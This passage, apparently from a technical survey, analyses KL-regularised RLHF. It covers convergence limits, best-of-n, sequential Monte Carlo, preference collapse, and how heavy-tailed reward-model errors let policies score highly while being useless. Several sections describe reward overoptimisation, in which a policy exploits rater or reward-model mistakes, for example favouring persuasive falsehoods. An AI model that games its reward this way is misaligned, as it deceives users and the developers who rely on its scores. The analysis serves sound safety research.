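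Huang and colleagues show that a run which reaches an expected reward within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, and stays there, must first pass through a policy that needs more than $\tfrac{1}{7}e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$ samples per best response. The number of gradient steps is at least

$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, at most 0.2. Without a penalty, they prove a stronger bound of $\frac{2}{315\alpha}e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$ steps. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the formulas give the following minimums.

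| ε | Samples per best response at the low point | Steps, any fixed penalty | Steps, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 390 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 10²⁷⁰ |

The bounds are almost uninformative at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and the exponential growth matters only when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller. The potential loss in reward is also small. A policy stuck on the second-best response earns $1 - 3\varepsilon$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it loses only 0.003.

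However, the distance from $\pi^*$ is not small. If $\beta = \varepsilon$, the tilted distribution makes the best response 10 times as likely as the second best, and a policy that always gives the second best is 2.4 nats from it. When $\beta$ is tiny, a policy can behave very differently from $\pi^*$ with very little loss in $J$.

Huang and colleagues simulated a similar problem with 102 responses to make the stall visible. The best response had reward 1 and a reference probability of 1/16, the second best had reward 0.8 and probability 1/3, and the rest had reward 0. They set $\beta$ to about 0.042, for which $\pi^*$ gives the best response 95.5% of the time. Training against the fixed reference plateaued for a long time and first reached an expected reward of 0.99 at step 7,364. A policy that always gave the second-best response would be 3.1 nats from $\pi^*$.

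### How strong can the penalty be?

The theorem is about reaching nearly the maximum reward, which is possible only with a weak penalty. In the construction, $\pi^*$ must be within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, which requires $\beta \le 3\varepsilon/\log 4$, or about $2.2\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/64, the result covers values of $\beta$ up to about 0.034 when rewards range from 0 to 1. With a stronger penalty, $\pi^*$ has a lower expected reward, and the theorem does not imply that training fails to reach $\pi^*$.

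Another theorem in the paper points the other way. For one prompt, suppose that the logits and the reward are linear in the same fixed features. With exact gradients and a suitable learning rate, the shortfall in $J$ after $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{D^2\,(1 + D/\beta)\,e^{D/\beta}}{2\beta T}$$

where $D$ depends on the features and rewards. In the simulated problem, $D$ is 1.81. With $\beta = 1.28$, the formula guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 after about 1,300 steps. With $\beta = 0.042$, it asks for about $7 \times 10^{23}$ steps, far more than the simulation needed, so it is very pessimistic for weak penalties.

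The target that training easily reaches is only modestly better than the reference model. With $\beta = 1.28$, $\pi^*$ gives the best response only 10% of the time, compared with 6% for the reference model.

Training can also be slow because the starting model's responses earn nearly equal rewards. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem by Razin and colleagues that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the starting model. With rewards of 0 and 1, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has about 1/250 of the variance of one that succeeds half the time, so the lower bound on its training time is about 6.3 times as high.

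Yang and colleagues speed up GRPO by changing the rewards within each group to increase their variance while keeping their average and order. This also changes the target. Their rule, applied to the whole four-response example with rewards limited to 0–3, replaces 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 0, 0.5, 3 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, this raises C's probability under the tilted distribution from 0.32 to 0.60 and lowers D's from 0.29 to 0.20, so faster training on the new rewards would lead away from the original $\pi^*$.

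### Moving the reference

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose using a strong penalty but periodically replacing the reference model with the newest policy. Each target then lies close to the current policy, so the policy can approach it without losing the best response. They call this approximate policy mirror descent. If every round reached its target exactly, the method would be repeated reward-weighted regression with exponential weights, and the expected reward after $t$ rounds would be within $\beta \log C / t$ of its maximum, where $C$ is the average number of samples the initial reference model needs to produce one best response.

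Real rounds are inexact, and their errors can accumulate. The main theorem allows for these errors if each round ends close enough to its own target. For most prompts, the policy's probability of producing a best response then never falls below half that of the original reference model. For 100 rounds and $C = 16$, each round must end within about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ nats of its target. Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary training. Their full guarantees, which also account for the number of samples and steps, assume a model that is linear in fixed features and treat each response as a single action.

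In the simulation, resetting the reference every 100 steps with $\beta = 1.28$ reached a reward of 0.99 at step 2,911. Resetting every 10 steps took 520 steps. Resetting was therefore 2.5 to 14 times faster than keeping the reference fixed, a large but not exponential improvement.

Each reset replaces the target with a more tilted one, and this sequence of targets can pass through the original $\pi^*$. The fixed-reference run's target had a tilt of $1/0.042 \approx 23.6$ times the reward, and 30 exact rounds at $\beta = 1.28$ add up to almost the same amount. At 100 steps per round, a developer who wanted the original $\pi^*$ could stop after about 3,000 steps, less than half of what the fixed-reference run needed. After 100 rounds, the total tilt corresponds to $\beta = 0.013$.

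### Is stopping early the same as a penalty?

Developers can also limit the divergence by training without the penalty and stopping early, usually because they distrust the reward at large divergences. In the idealised case of repeated reward-weighted regression with exponential weights and small steps, the policy moves through the tilted distributions from large $\beta$ to small, so stopping at the right moment gives exactly $\pi^*$, the optimum of the penalised objective.

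Ordinary gradient ascent on logits follows a different path, because each logit's update is also multiplied by that response's probability. In the four-response example, following the exact gradient of expected reward until the policy's expected reward equals that of $\pi^*$ gives the second row below.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
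| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| Unpenalised training, stopped | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 1.76 | 0.70 |

D has the highest reward but starts at 5% probability, so its logit grows more slowly than C's. The stopped policy reaches the same reward with more divergence from the reference policy and ends 0.16 nats from $\pi^*$.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made a related comparison with PPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid collecting many human judgements, they treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then used these proxies as the reward when training the policy. When they varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty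 made the gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping training early.

At the same divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one. Since $J$ contains the proxy reward, the penalized runs also had a higher $J$ for any $\beta$, so by the objective-gap identity they were closer to the corresponding tilted distribution. Stopping early therefore gave the same gold reward as using a penalty, but left the policy farther from $\pi^*$. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

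### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs no training, and if no two responses tie, its divergence from the reference model has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With only a few possible responses, draws often repeat, so the divergence is smaller than the formula gives. For best-of-4 in the four-response example, the divergence is 0.57, while the formula gives 0.64.

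For normally distributed rewards, we can calculate how close best-of-$n$ comes to a tilted distribution. Let $K$ be a policy's divergence from the reference model, $G$ its reward gain and $s$ the standard deviation of the reference model's rewards. Inserting the Gaussian formula for $\log Z$ into the objective-gap identity and choosing the best $\beta$ gives

$$\min_\beta \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta) = K - \frac{G^2}{2s^2}$$

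where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the tilted distribution for that $\beta$. With $s = 1$, the results for best-of-$n$ are as follows.

| n | KL from the reference model | Reward gain | Largest gain possible at that KL | KL to the nearest tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 0.66 |

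Best-of-$n$ earns 91% to 94% of the largest possible gain, and its distance from the nearest tilted distribution grows slowly.

PPO did worse by this standard. Gao and colleagues found that it needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimisation. When two policies have equal divergence, the one with the higher proxy reward is closer to the tilted distribution $\pi^*$ for every $\beta$. Best-of-$n$ therefore approximated $\pi^*$ better than PPO did, even though RLHF uses PPO to reach it. These PPO runs had no KL penalty, so a penalised run might come closer.

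Gao and colleagues caution against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. These changes do matter when measuring the distance from $\pi^*$, since each one moves the policy away from it.

### Reward and the square root of the divergence

Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that reward grew in proportion to the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues also saw the proxy reward eventually grow roughly this way for both PPO and best-of-$n$, although a straight line fitted the best-of-$n$ data poorly.

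The Gaussian formula predicts such a line for tilted distributions, with a gain of $s\sqrt{2K}$, but many other policies also produce one. Near the reference model, a small change in the parameters alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Any direction that improves the reward therefore gives a straight line at first, however inefficient it is.

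The line can also continue at larger divergences. Best-of-$n$ with normal rewards has a nearly constant slope, between 1.29 and 1.33 for the values of $n$ in the table, compared with 1.41 for tilted distributions. If half the divergence always came from changes unrelated to reward, the gain would be $s\sqrt{K}$. This is exactly straight in $\sqrt{K}$, but at 10 nats the policy would be 5 nats from the nearest tilted distribution.

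The slope is therefore more informative than the shape, but using it requires knowing the spread of rewards under the reference model for each prompt and checking that those rewards are approximately normally distributed. A curve averaged over prompts doesn't show either.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends a formula found for PPO to DPO and similar methods. Gao and colleagues had found that the gold reward under PPO follows $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d = \sqrt{K}$ and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, so the paper fits the formula to win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence. PPO and DPO can end at quite different policies, so a good fit to the same formula is not evidence that either has reached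 $\pi^*$.

### Measuring the remaining distance

The objective-gap identity gives the distance for one prompt directly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \log Z - \frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

We can estimate $J(\pi)$ from the policy's own samples, but the usual estimate of $\log Z$ is too low on average. In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, the true $\log Z$ is 1.232, but the estimate averages 0.75 with one reference sample and 0.92 with two. For the uniform policy, whose $J$ is 1.189, using two samples would give an average estimated distance of −0.27 nats, even though the true distance cannot be negative.

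A value of $\log Z$ that is too low makes the policy look closer to the target than it is. To show that a policy is close, one needs an upper bound on $\log Z$, and samples from $\pi^*$ provide one:

$$\log Z \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

The right-hand side exceeds $\log Z$ by the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$. For the uniform policy, the right-hand side is 1.271, so the policy is at most 0.082 nats from $\pi^*$. The true distance is 0.043 nats. Rejection sampling can supply exact samples from $\pi^*$ when the tilt is mild, but when the tilt is strong, it requires the same heavy computation that made training necessary.

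A check that takes less computation uses the fact that $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same for every response when $\pi = \pi^*$. If the policy is close to $\pi^*$, its distance from $\pi^*$ is approximately the variance of this quantity over the policy's samples, divided by $2\beta^2$. This gives 0.047 for the uniform policy.

Like any method that uses only the policy's own samples, this check cannot detect responses that the policy has stopped producing. Suppose a policy is $\pi^*$ restricted to a set of responses that holds half of its probability, then rescaled to sum to one. The quantity is constant over everything this policy produces, so the estimated distance is zero, while the true distance is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The estimate would also mislead after a coverage collapse, when the best response is too rare to appear in a sample.

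Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO's reward with the estimated reward of the exact solution, and this comparison doesn't depend on PPO's own samples in this way. The task was relatively easy because continuations were only 24 tokens long, but PPO still fell short of the estimate at first.

### Sampling from the target without training

One can produce responses from $\pi^*$ by leaving the reference model unchanged and using more computation for each answer. Best-of-$n$ does this approximately, but the number of responses it needs grows exponentially with the divergence. It takes about 400 responses per answer to reach 5 nats and about 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried, to reach 10. In the construction with the rare best response, best-of-$n$ needs only 26 responses to return the best one 99% of the time, while gradient training can take exponentially long.

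Best-of-$n$ also has no fixed target, because it returns the highest-reward response more and more often as $n$ grows. Sampling one of the $n$ responses with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ does converge to $\pi^*$ as $n$ grows, but it has the same small-batch bias as normalised weights in fine-tuning.

Sequential Monte Carlo, which Hwang and colleagues use in Agentic Monte Carlo, improves on this by selecting among parallel copies before their responses are finished. With exact soft values $F$, a copy's weight at each selection is $e^{(F(s') - F(s))/\beta}$, where $s$ is its text at the previous selection and $s'$ is its text now.

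In the two-token version of the example, about 55 of 100 copies start with "Yes". Resampling with weights of 0.80 for "Yes" and 1.25 for "No" reduces that to about 44, which matches $\pi^*$. The copies then write their second token, and a final weighting by $e^{(r - F)/\beta}$ corrects the remaining difference from $\pi^*$.

An inaccurate value function doesn't change the target. If the first selection used expected reward instead of soft value, only 30 copies would start with "Yes" afterward. But the final weights divide by the same estimate, so the error cancels. With unlimited copies, 44% of the weighted result would still start with "Yes". Controlled decoding from expected reward has no such correction, so its error remains.

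With a limited number of copies, a poor estimate can discard good attempts, and later weights cannot restore them. Hwang and colleagues faced this risk because they used only 15 copies and an approximate value network. They trained the network as if $\beta$ were 1 and adjusted the temperature afterwards.

They also kept the copy with the highest reward instead of drawing one by weight. In the four-response example, even if 15 independent samples followed $\pi^*$ exactly, the best of them would be D more than 99% of the time, compared with 29% for a single sample. Keeping the best copy is sensible for an agent that has to finish a task, but the selected answer no longer follows the tilted distribution.

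## Is the optimal distribution the one that developers want?

Developers want the tilted distribution $\pi^*$ only if the reward is accurate enough for the chosen $\beta$ and the reference model's tendencies are worth keeping. When one of these conditions fails, as often happens, training that stops short of $\pi^*$ can produce a better model than exact optimisation would, but only some ways of stopping short help.

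### One best answer or a distribution?

In 2022, other alignment researchers objected to Korbak and colleagues' case for aiming at a Bayesian posterior. They argued that a developer should usually want the single answer that looks best, with no randomness. In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, the tilted distribution gives the best answer, D, only 29% of the time, so if the reward is right, a sampled answer is usually worse than D.

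Variety matters when someone wants several answers, such as ten names for a café. The critics would reward it directly by scoring each name in light of those already proposed, so that a repeat gets a low score. The best policy could then be deterministic and still produce ten different names. Staying close to web text also gives some variety, but the critics saw this as a stopgap. They valued the KL penalty mainly during training, because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

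The opposing view is that the policy should stay close to human text. If people can never reliably reward a quality such as truthfulness, staying close limits how far the policy can exploit their mistakes. It also makes the reward model's task easier, because the model only has to score text similar to what people write.

A third view was that the choice hardly matters under light optimisation, because any method that raises the reward while limiting how far the policy moves will work. Best-of-$n$ sampling supports this, since it achieves over 90% of the largest possible gain when rewards are normally distributed. The argument is weaker for long PPO runs, which move much further from the reference model for the same amount of optimisation.

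Part of the dispute is about what the model is for. An agent that chooses actions needs one good action in each situation, but a model that people use for predictions is more useful if its probabilities still reflect what it learned from human text.

### The policy as a conditional of the pretrained model

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* for staying close to the pretrained model. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the world whose only evidence is the text people collect. A prompt conditions this predictor on an observation, and the model then generates what would probably follow. They count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way to condition. This is literally true for a hard constraint, while graded rewards give a softer kind of conditioning.

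Their motive is safety. They expect a model that only predicts to be easier to train than one that reliably pursues some other goal, because prediction is a simple objective. Developers would then steer the predictor by choosing what it predicts, for example the work of a careful human researcher rather than the output of a malicious AI.

How much the prior protects against errors in the reward depends on $\beta$. Suppose that raters like both honest explanations and persuasive falsehoods, and that the reference model writes the falsehoods 100 times less often. If both earn the same reward, $\pi^*$ keeps the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of honesty. If the falsehoods earn one unit more, the odds fall to 37 to 1 with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, falsehoods become 220 times as likely as honest explanations. Given this error in the reward, honest explanations remain more likely only if $\beta$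 is above about 0.22.

Conditioning also has a limit that no choice of $\beta$ removes. Hubinger and colleagues stress that one can condition a predictor on observations but not on facts. For example, conditioning on a camera showing a diamond in its vault does not guarantee that the diamond is there, because a thief may have put a picture in front of the lens. A reward model has the same weakness, because it can select text that raters would approve of, and some of that text is false.

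Hubinger and colleagues are unsure that prediction is the best framework for models trained with RLHF. Inexact training adds to the doubt. Gradient ascent without a penalty, for example, can increase the odds of one answer over another that earns the same reward. This doesn't lower the reward, so a developer who only wants correct answers may not mind. But conditioning the pretrained model should preserve those odds, so the trained model is no longer a conditional of the pretrained one.

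### What happens to a 60–40 split?

The reference model also passes on its biases. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show this by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the first response. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$, so

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

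The table gives the first response's share of the pair's total probability under $\pi^*$.

| Share under the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% | 99.8% |

The optimum reproduces the annotators' 60% split when $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives both responses equal probability. If the reference model gives the first response 10% probability, a $\beta$ of about 0.16 also produces 60%. If it gives that response 90%, no positive $\beta$ produces 60%, because the reward only raises the probability further. The reference odds vary from prompt to prompt, so a single $\beta$ cannot match the annotators on every prompt.

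Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. When the reference model almost never gives one of the two answers, the trained model almost never gives it either, even with a perfect reward model and exact optimisation. This can happen even to the answer that the majority prefers, as in the table's first row with $\beta = 1$. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias, because the reference probability still multiplies the result.

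To see how common extreme odds are, the researchers sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open language models. In many pairs, one response had nearly all of the pair's probability. The researchers suspect that length is responsible, since the probability of a response shrinks with every added token. This weakens the evidence that opinions disappear, because people can express a common opinion in many ways, each of which may be rare.

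### Matching the annotators instead

Their remedy is preference matching, a policy with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$. They look for a regulariser $R(\pi)$ to add to the reward so that this policy is the optimum. The condition reduces to a differential equation,

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0$$

and its solution is $-\log \pi$, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. On average, this regulariser is the entropy of the policy. Preference matching is therefore the KL-regularised problem with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference model.

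Ziegler and colleagues had earlier obtained gibberish with an entropy bonus, and the small model failed in a similar way here. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose to about 2,300, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48.

Even if the text stayed fluent, the probability that exact preference matching gives to an opinion would depend on how many wordings the opinion has. Suppose the reference model recommends coffee half the time, always in the same sentence, and tea half the time, spread evenly over 1,000 sentences. If 60% of people prefer coffee and the reward depends only on the drink, $\pi^*$ with $\beta = 1$ recommends coffee 60% of the time, because the reference model's higher probability for the coffee sentence offsets the larger number of tea sentences. Exact preference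 matching makes the coffee sentence only 1.5 times as likely as each tea sentence, so it recommends coffee 0.15% of the time.

The practical version uses the entropy term only where the reference probability exceeds a threshold, and an ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. The experiments used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. At most ten complete responses to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.1 or more, so the code presumably applies the threshold to individual tokens.

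Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the model's and the reward model's preferences within sampled pairs. With $\beta = 1$, it fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's average answer length also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Answers of similar length tend to have less extreme probability ratios, so length may explain part of the drop.

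Whether a model should match the split in labellers' preferences depends on the question. Xiao and colleagues intend matching for prompts without a single correct answer. A 60–40 split can also come from careless labelling, in which case a model that matches it reproduces the noise. A restaurant owner who asks which dish customers prefer would learn more from a model that states the split than from one that names the less popular dish 40% of the time.

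### Inherited mistakes

Developers rarely want to preserve the reference model's error rate on questions with a checkable answer. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a KL penalty in either direction keeps the optimal distribution's success rate below 100% whenever the reference model is imperfect. The shortfall is largest on problems that the reference model rarely solves.

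The paper splits the divergence from the reference model into parts for the success rate, the mix of correct answers and the mix of wrong answers. Its method, CoKL, penalises only changes in the mix of correct answers. The optimal policy under this penalty is always correct and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers. $\pi^*$ approaches the same policy as $\beta$ approaches zero. CoKL needs a reliable check of correctness and some correct answers from the reference model, and it applies no penalty to prompts for which the reference model gives none.

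### When a high score is a mistake

A learned reward has no such guarantee. Exact optimisation does not prevent reward overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality that people care about falls. Suppose that D's reward of 3 in the four-response example should be 0, while the other rewards are correct.

| Policy | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.75 | 0.60 |
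| Tilted distribution, β = 2 | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 0.5 | 2.55 | 0.60 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

The true reward rises at first because the tilt also favours C, which is a good answer, then falls once D dominates. Better optimisation cannot prevent this fall, because every trained policy in the table is already the exact optimum for its $\beta$.

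Real reward models make mistakes of this kind. In Du and colleagues' experiments, a reward model scored a long, partly irrelevant answer 29 points above a short, correct one. With $\beta = 1$ on that scale, the tilt would multiply the long answer's odds relative to the short one by about four trillion.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when a KL penalty can contain such errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward as $r = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay:

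$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(r > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

If the learned reward of the reference model's responses is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has an expected reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference model below $\varepsilon$.

The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of responses above it to $c/t$. These responses add at least about $c$ to the expected reward. The cost in divergence is roughly

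$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{P(r > t)}$$

which approaches zero as $t$ grows. For example, let $P(r > t) = t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$ and $c = 10$. With a threshold of 10,000, the policy produces an extreme response once in a thousand attempts. It gains about 15 units of reward for 0.02 nats. With normally distributed rewards of variance 1, the same gain would take at least 112 nats.

If the true utility $V$ is not heavy-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average. The policy then gets a very high learned reward while being no more useful than the reference model.

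In this setting the partition function, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, is infinite for every $\beta$, so $J$ has no maximum and the tilted distribution $\pi^*$ does not exist. A real language model with a limit on response length can write only finitely many responses, so its reward has a maximum and $\pi^*$ exists. But $\pi^*$ may consist almost entirely of errors. Suppose the reference model writes some meaningless string once in a trillion responses, and the reward model mistakenly gives that string a reward of 100 and everything else about 0. For any $\beta$ below about 3.6, $\pi^*$ writes that string more than half the time.

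The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but training may never find them. If the policy stays near the reference model, the string has about a two-in-a-million chance of appearing in two million samples. Training could still approach the string gradually if similar strings earn slightly higher scores. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence grow together. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs. In that case, once the reward is large, the policy can gain more from making its rare errors more extreme than from improving its ordinary answers.

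### Errors with light tails

The outlook is better if $V$ and $X$ are independent and neither is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues state that the average of $V$ under $\pi^*$ then grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided $V$ has no upper limit. This is because $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ splits into a factor for $V$ and a factor for $X$, so the error does not affect the tilt on $V$. Strictly, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ must be finite for every $\beta$, which rules out exponential tails too. If $V$ and $X$ are both normal with variance 1, half of the gain in learned reward is a gain in $V$ at every $\beta$.

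Independence is a strong assumption, and an error that averages zero at every level of utility is not enough. In a counterexample from the paper, $V$ is normal with variance 1. The error has variance 4 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. High scores then come mostly from large errors on mediocre responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, an accurate reward would raise the average utility to 10, but this one raises it to only 0.9. The limit for small $\beta$ is 1. (The paper gives a limit of 0 for a related procedure that keeps only responses above a threshold, but that limit also appears to be 1.)

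Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, as were the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, with a divergence of 13.35 nats. A policy that kept only the best of about every 600,000 responses would have the same divergence.

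This is mild evidence against catastrophic errors in those two models. We can learn little from a sample of 16,000 about responses that appear once in a billion, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. The tests also measured the reward rather than its error. However, Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall during training, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and utility depend on each other.

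Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can create a new error. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a very large loss than for a loss at the cap.

### Penalising doubtful rewards

The KL penalty is the same whether a response's reward score is well supported or a guess. Several methods therefore train an ensemble of reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance of their scores from the reward. In the earlier example, response A certainly has reward 1, while response B has the same average reward but a variance of 9. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, subtracting a tenth of the variance lowers B's probability from 50% to 29%.

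Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid the cost of an ensemble. They use the reward model's final internal representation $e(x,y)$ of a prompt and response, and estimate the uncertainty as

$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}$$

The matrix $M$ summarises the representations of the preference data, and $b$ sets the confidence level. The uncertainty is large for responses unlike any that the annotators compared. The formula is based on a theorem about infinitely wide networks, so it is an approximation for real models.

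AdvPO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, trains the policy against the worst reward function that is still plausible given the data. This is less pessimistic than assuming the worst about each response separately, because a single function has to apply to all responses. Zhang and colleagues report better results than standard PPO in dialogue and summarisation, in evaluations that involved human judges.

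Penalising the reward model's uncertainty changes the target distribution but does not correct errors that annotators share. If annotators consistently prefer confident falsehoods, more data of the same kind lowers the reward model's uncertainty while leaving its scores wrong.

### Which shortfalls protect?

The four-response example shows the effects of different departures from $\pi^*$ when the reward is correct and when D's score is wrong. The target is the tilted distribution with $\beta = 0.5$.

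| Policy | True reward if all scores are right | True reward if D is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution, β = 0.5 | 2.55 | 0.60 |
| Half of the tilt | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Always C | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Optimum for the penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π), β = 0.5 | 2.53 | 0.22 |
| Nearly always A, as in the DPO example | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Applying only half of the tilt gives up some reward if the scores are right but limits the damage if they are wrong. Stopping training early can weaken the tilt in this way, and so can the bias from normalising weights in small batches.

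A policy that always answers C no longer gives the highest-scoring response, as in the coverage collapse that Huang and colleagues studied. It does well in both columns only because C is good. If C's score were the mistaken one instead, this policy would earn nothing, while $\pi^*$ would earn 2.02. Losing a response protects users only if that response was overrated, and nothing in the training process shows whether it was.

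The reversed-penalty policy performs almost the same as $\pi^*$ when the scores are right, but much worse when D is worthless, because it puts more probability on the top-scoring response. The reversed penalty can still suit tasks with checkable answers, because it allows a much higher success rate on very hard problems than the usual penalty. The DPO policy is harmful in both columns because it moves probability to a response that has no comparisons in the data.

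Protection that comes from weak optimisation also disappears when longer training or a better algorithm brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$. A developer who distrusts the reward can get the benefit of a partial tilt more reliably by choosing a larger $\beta$.
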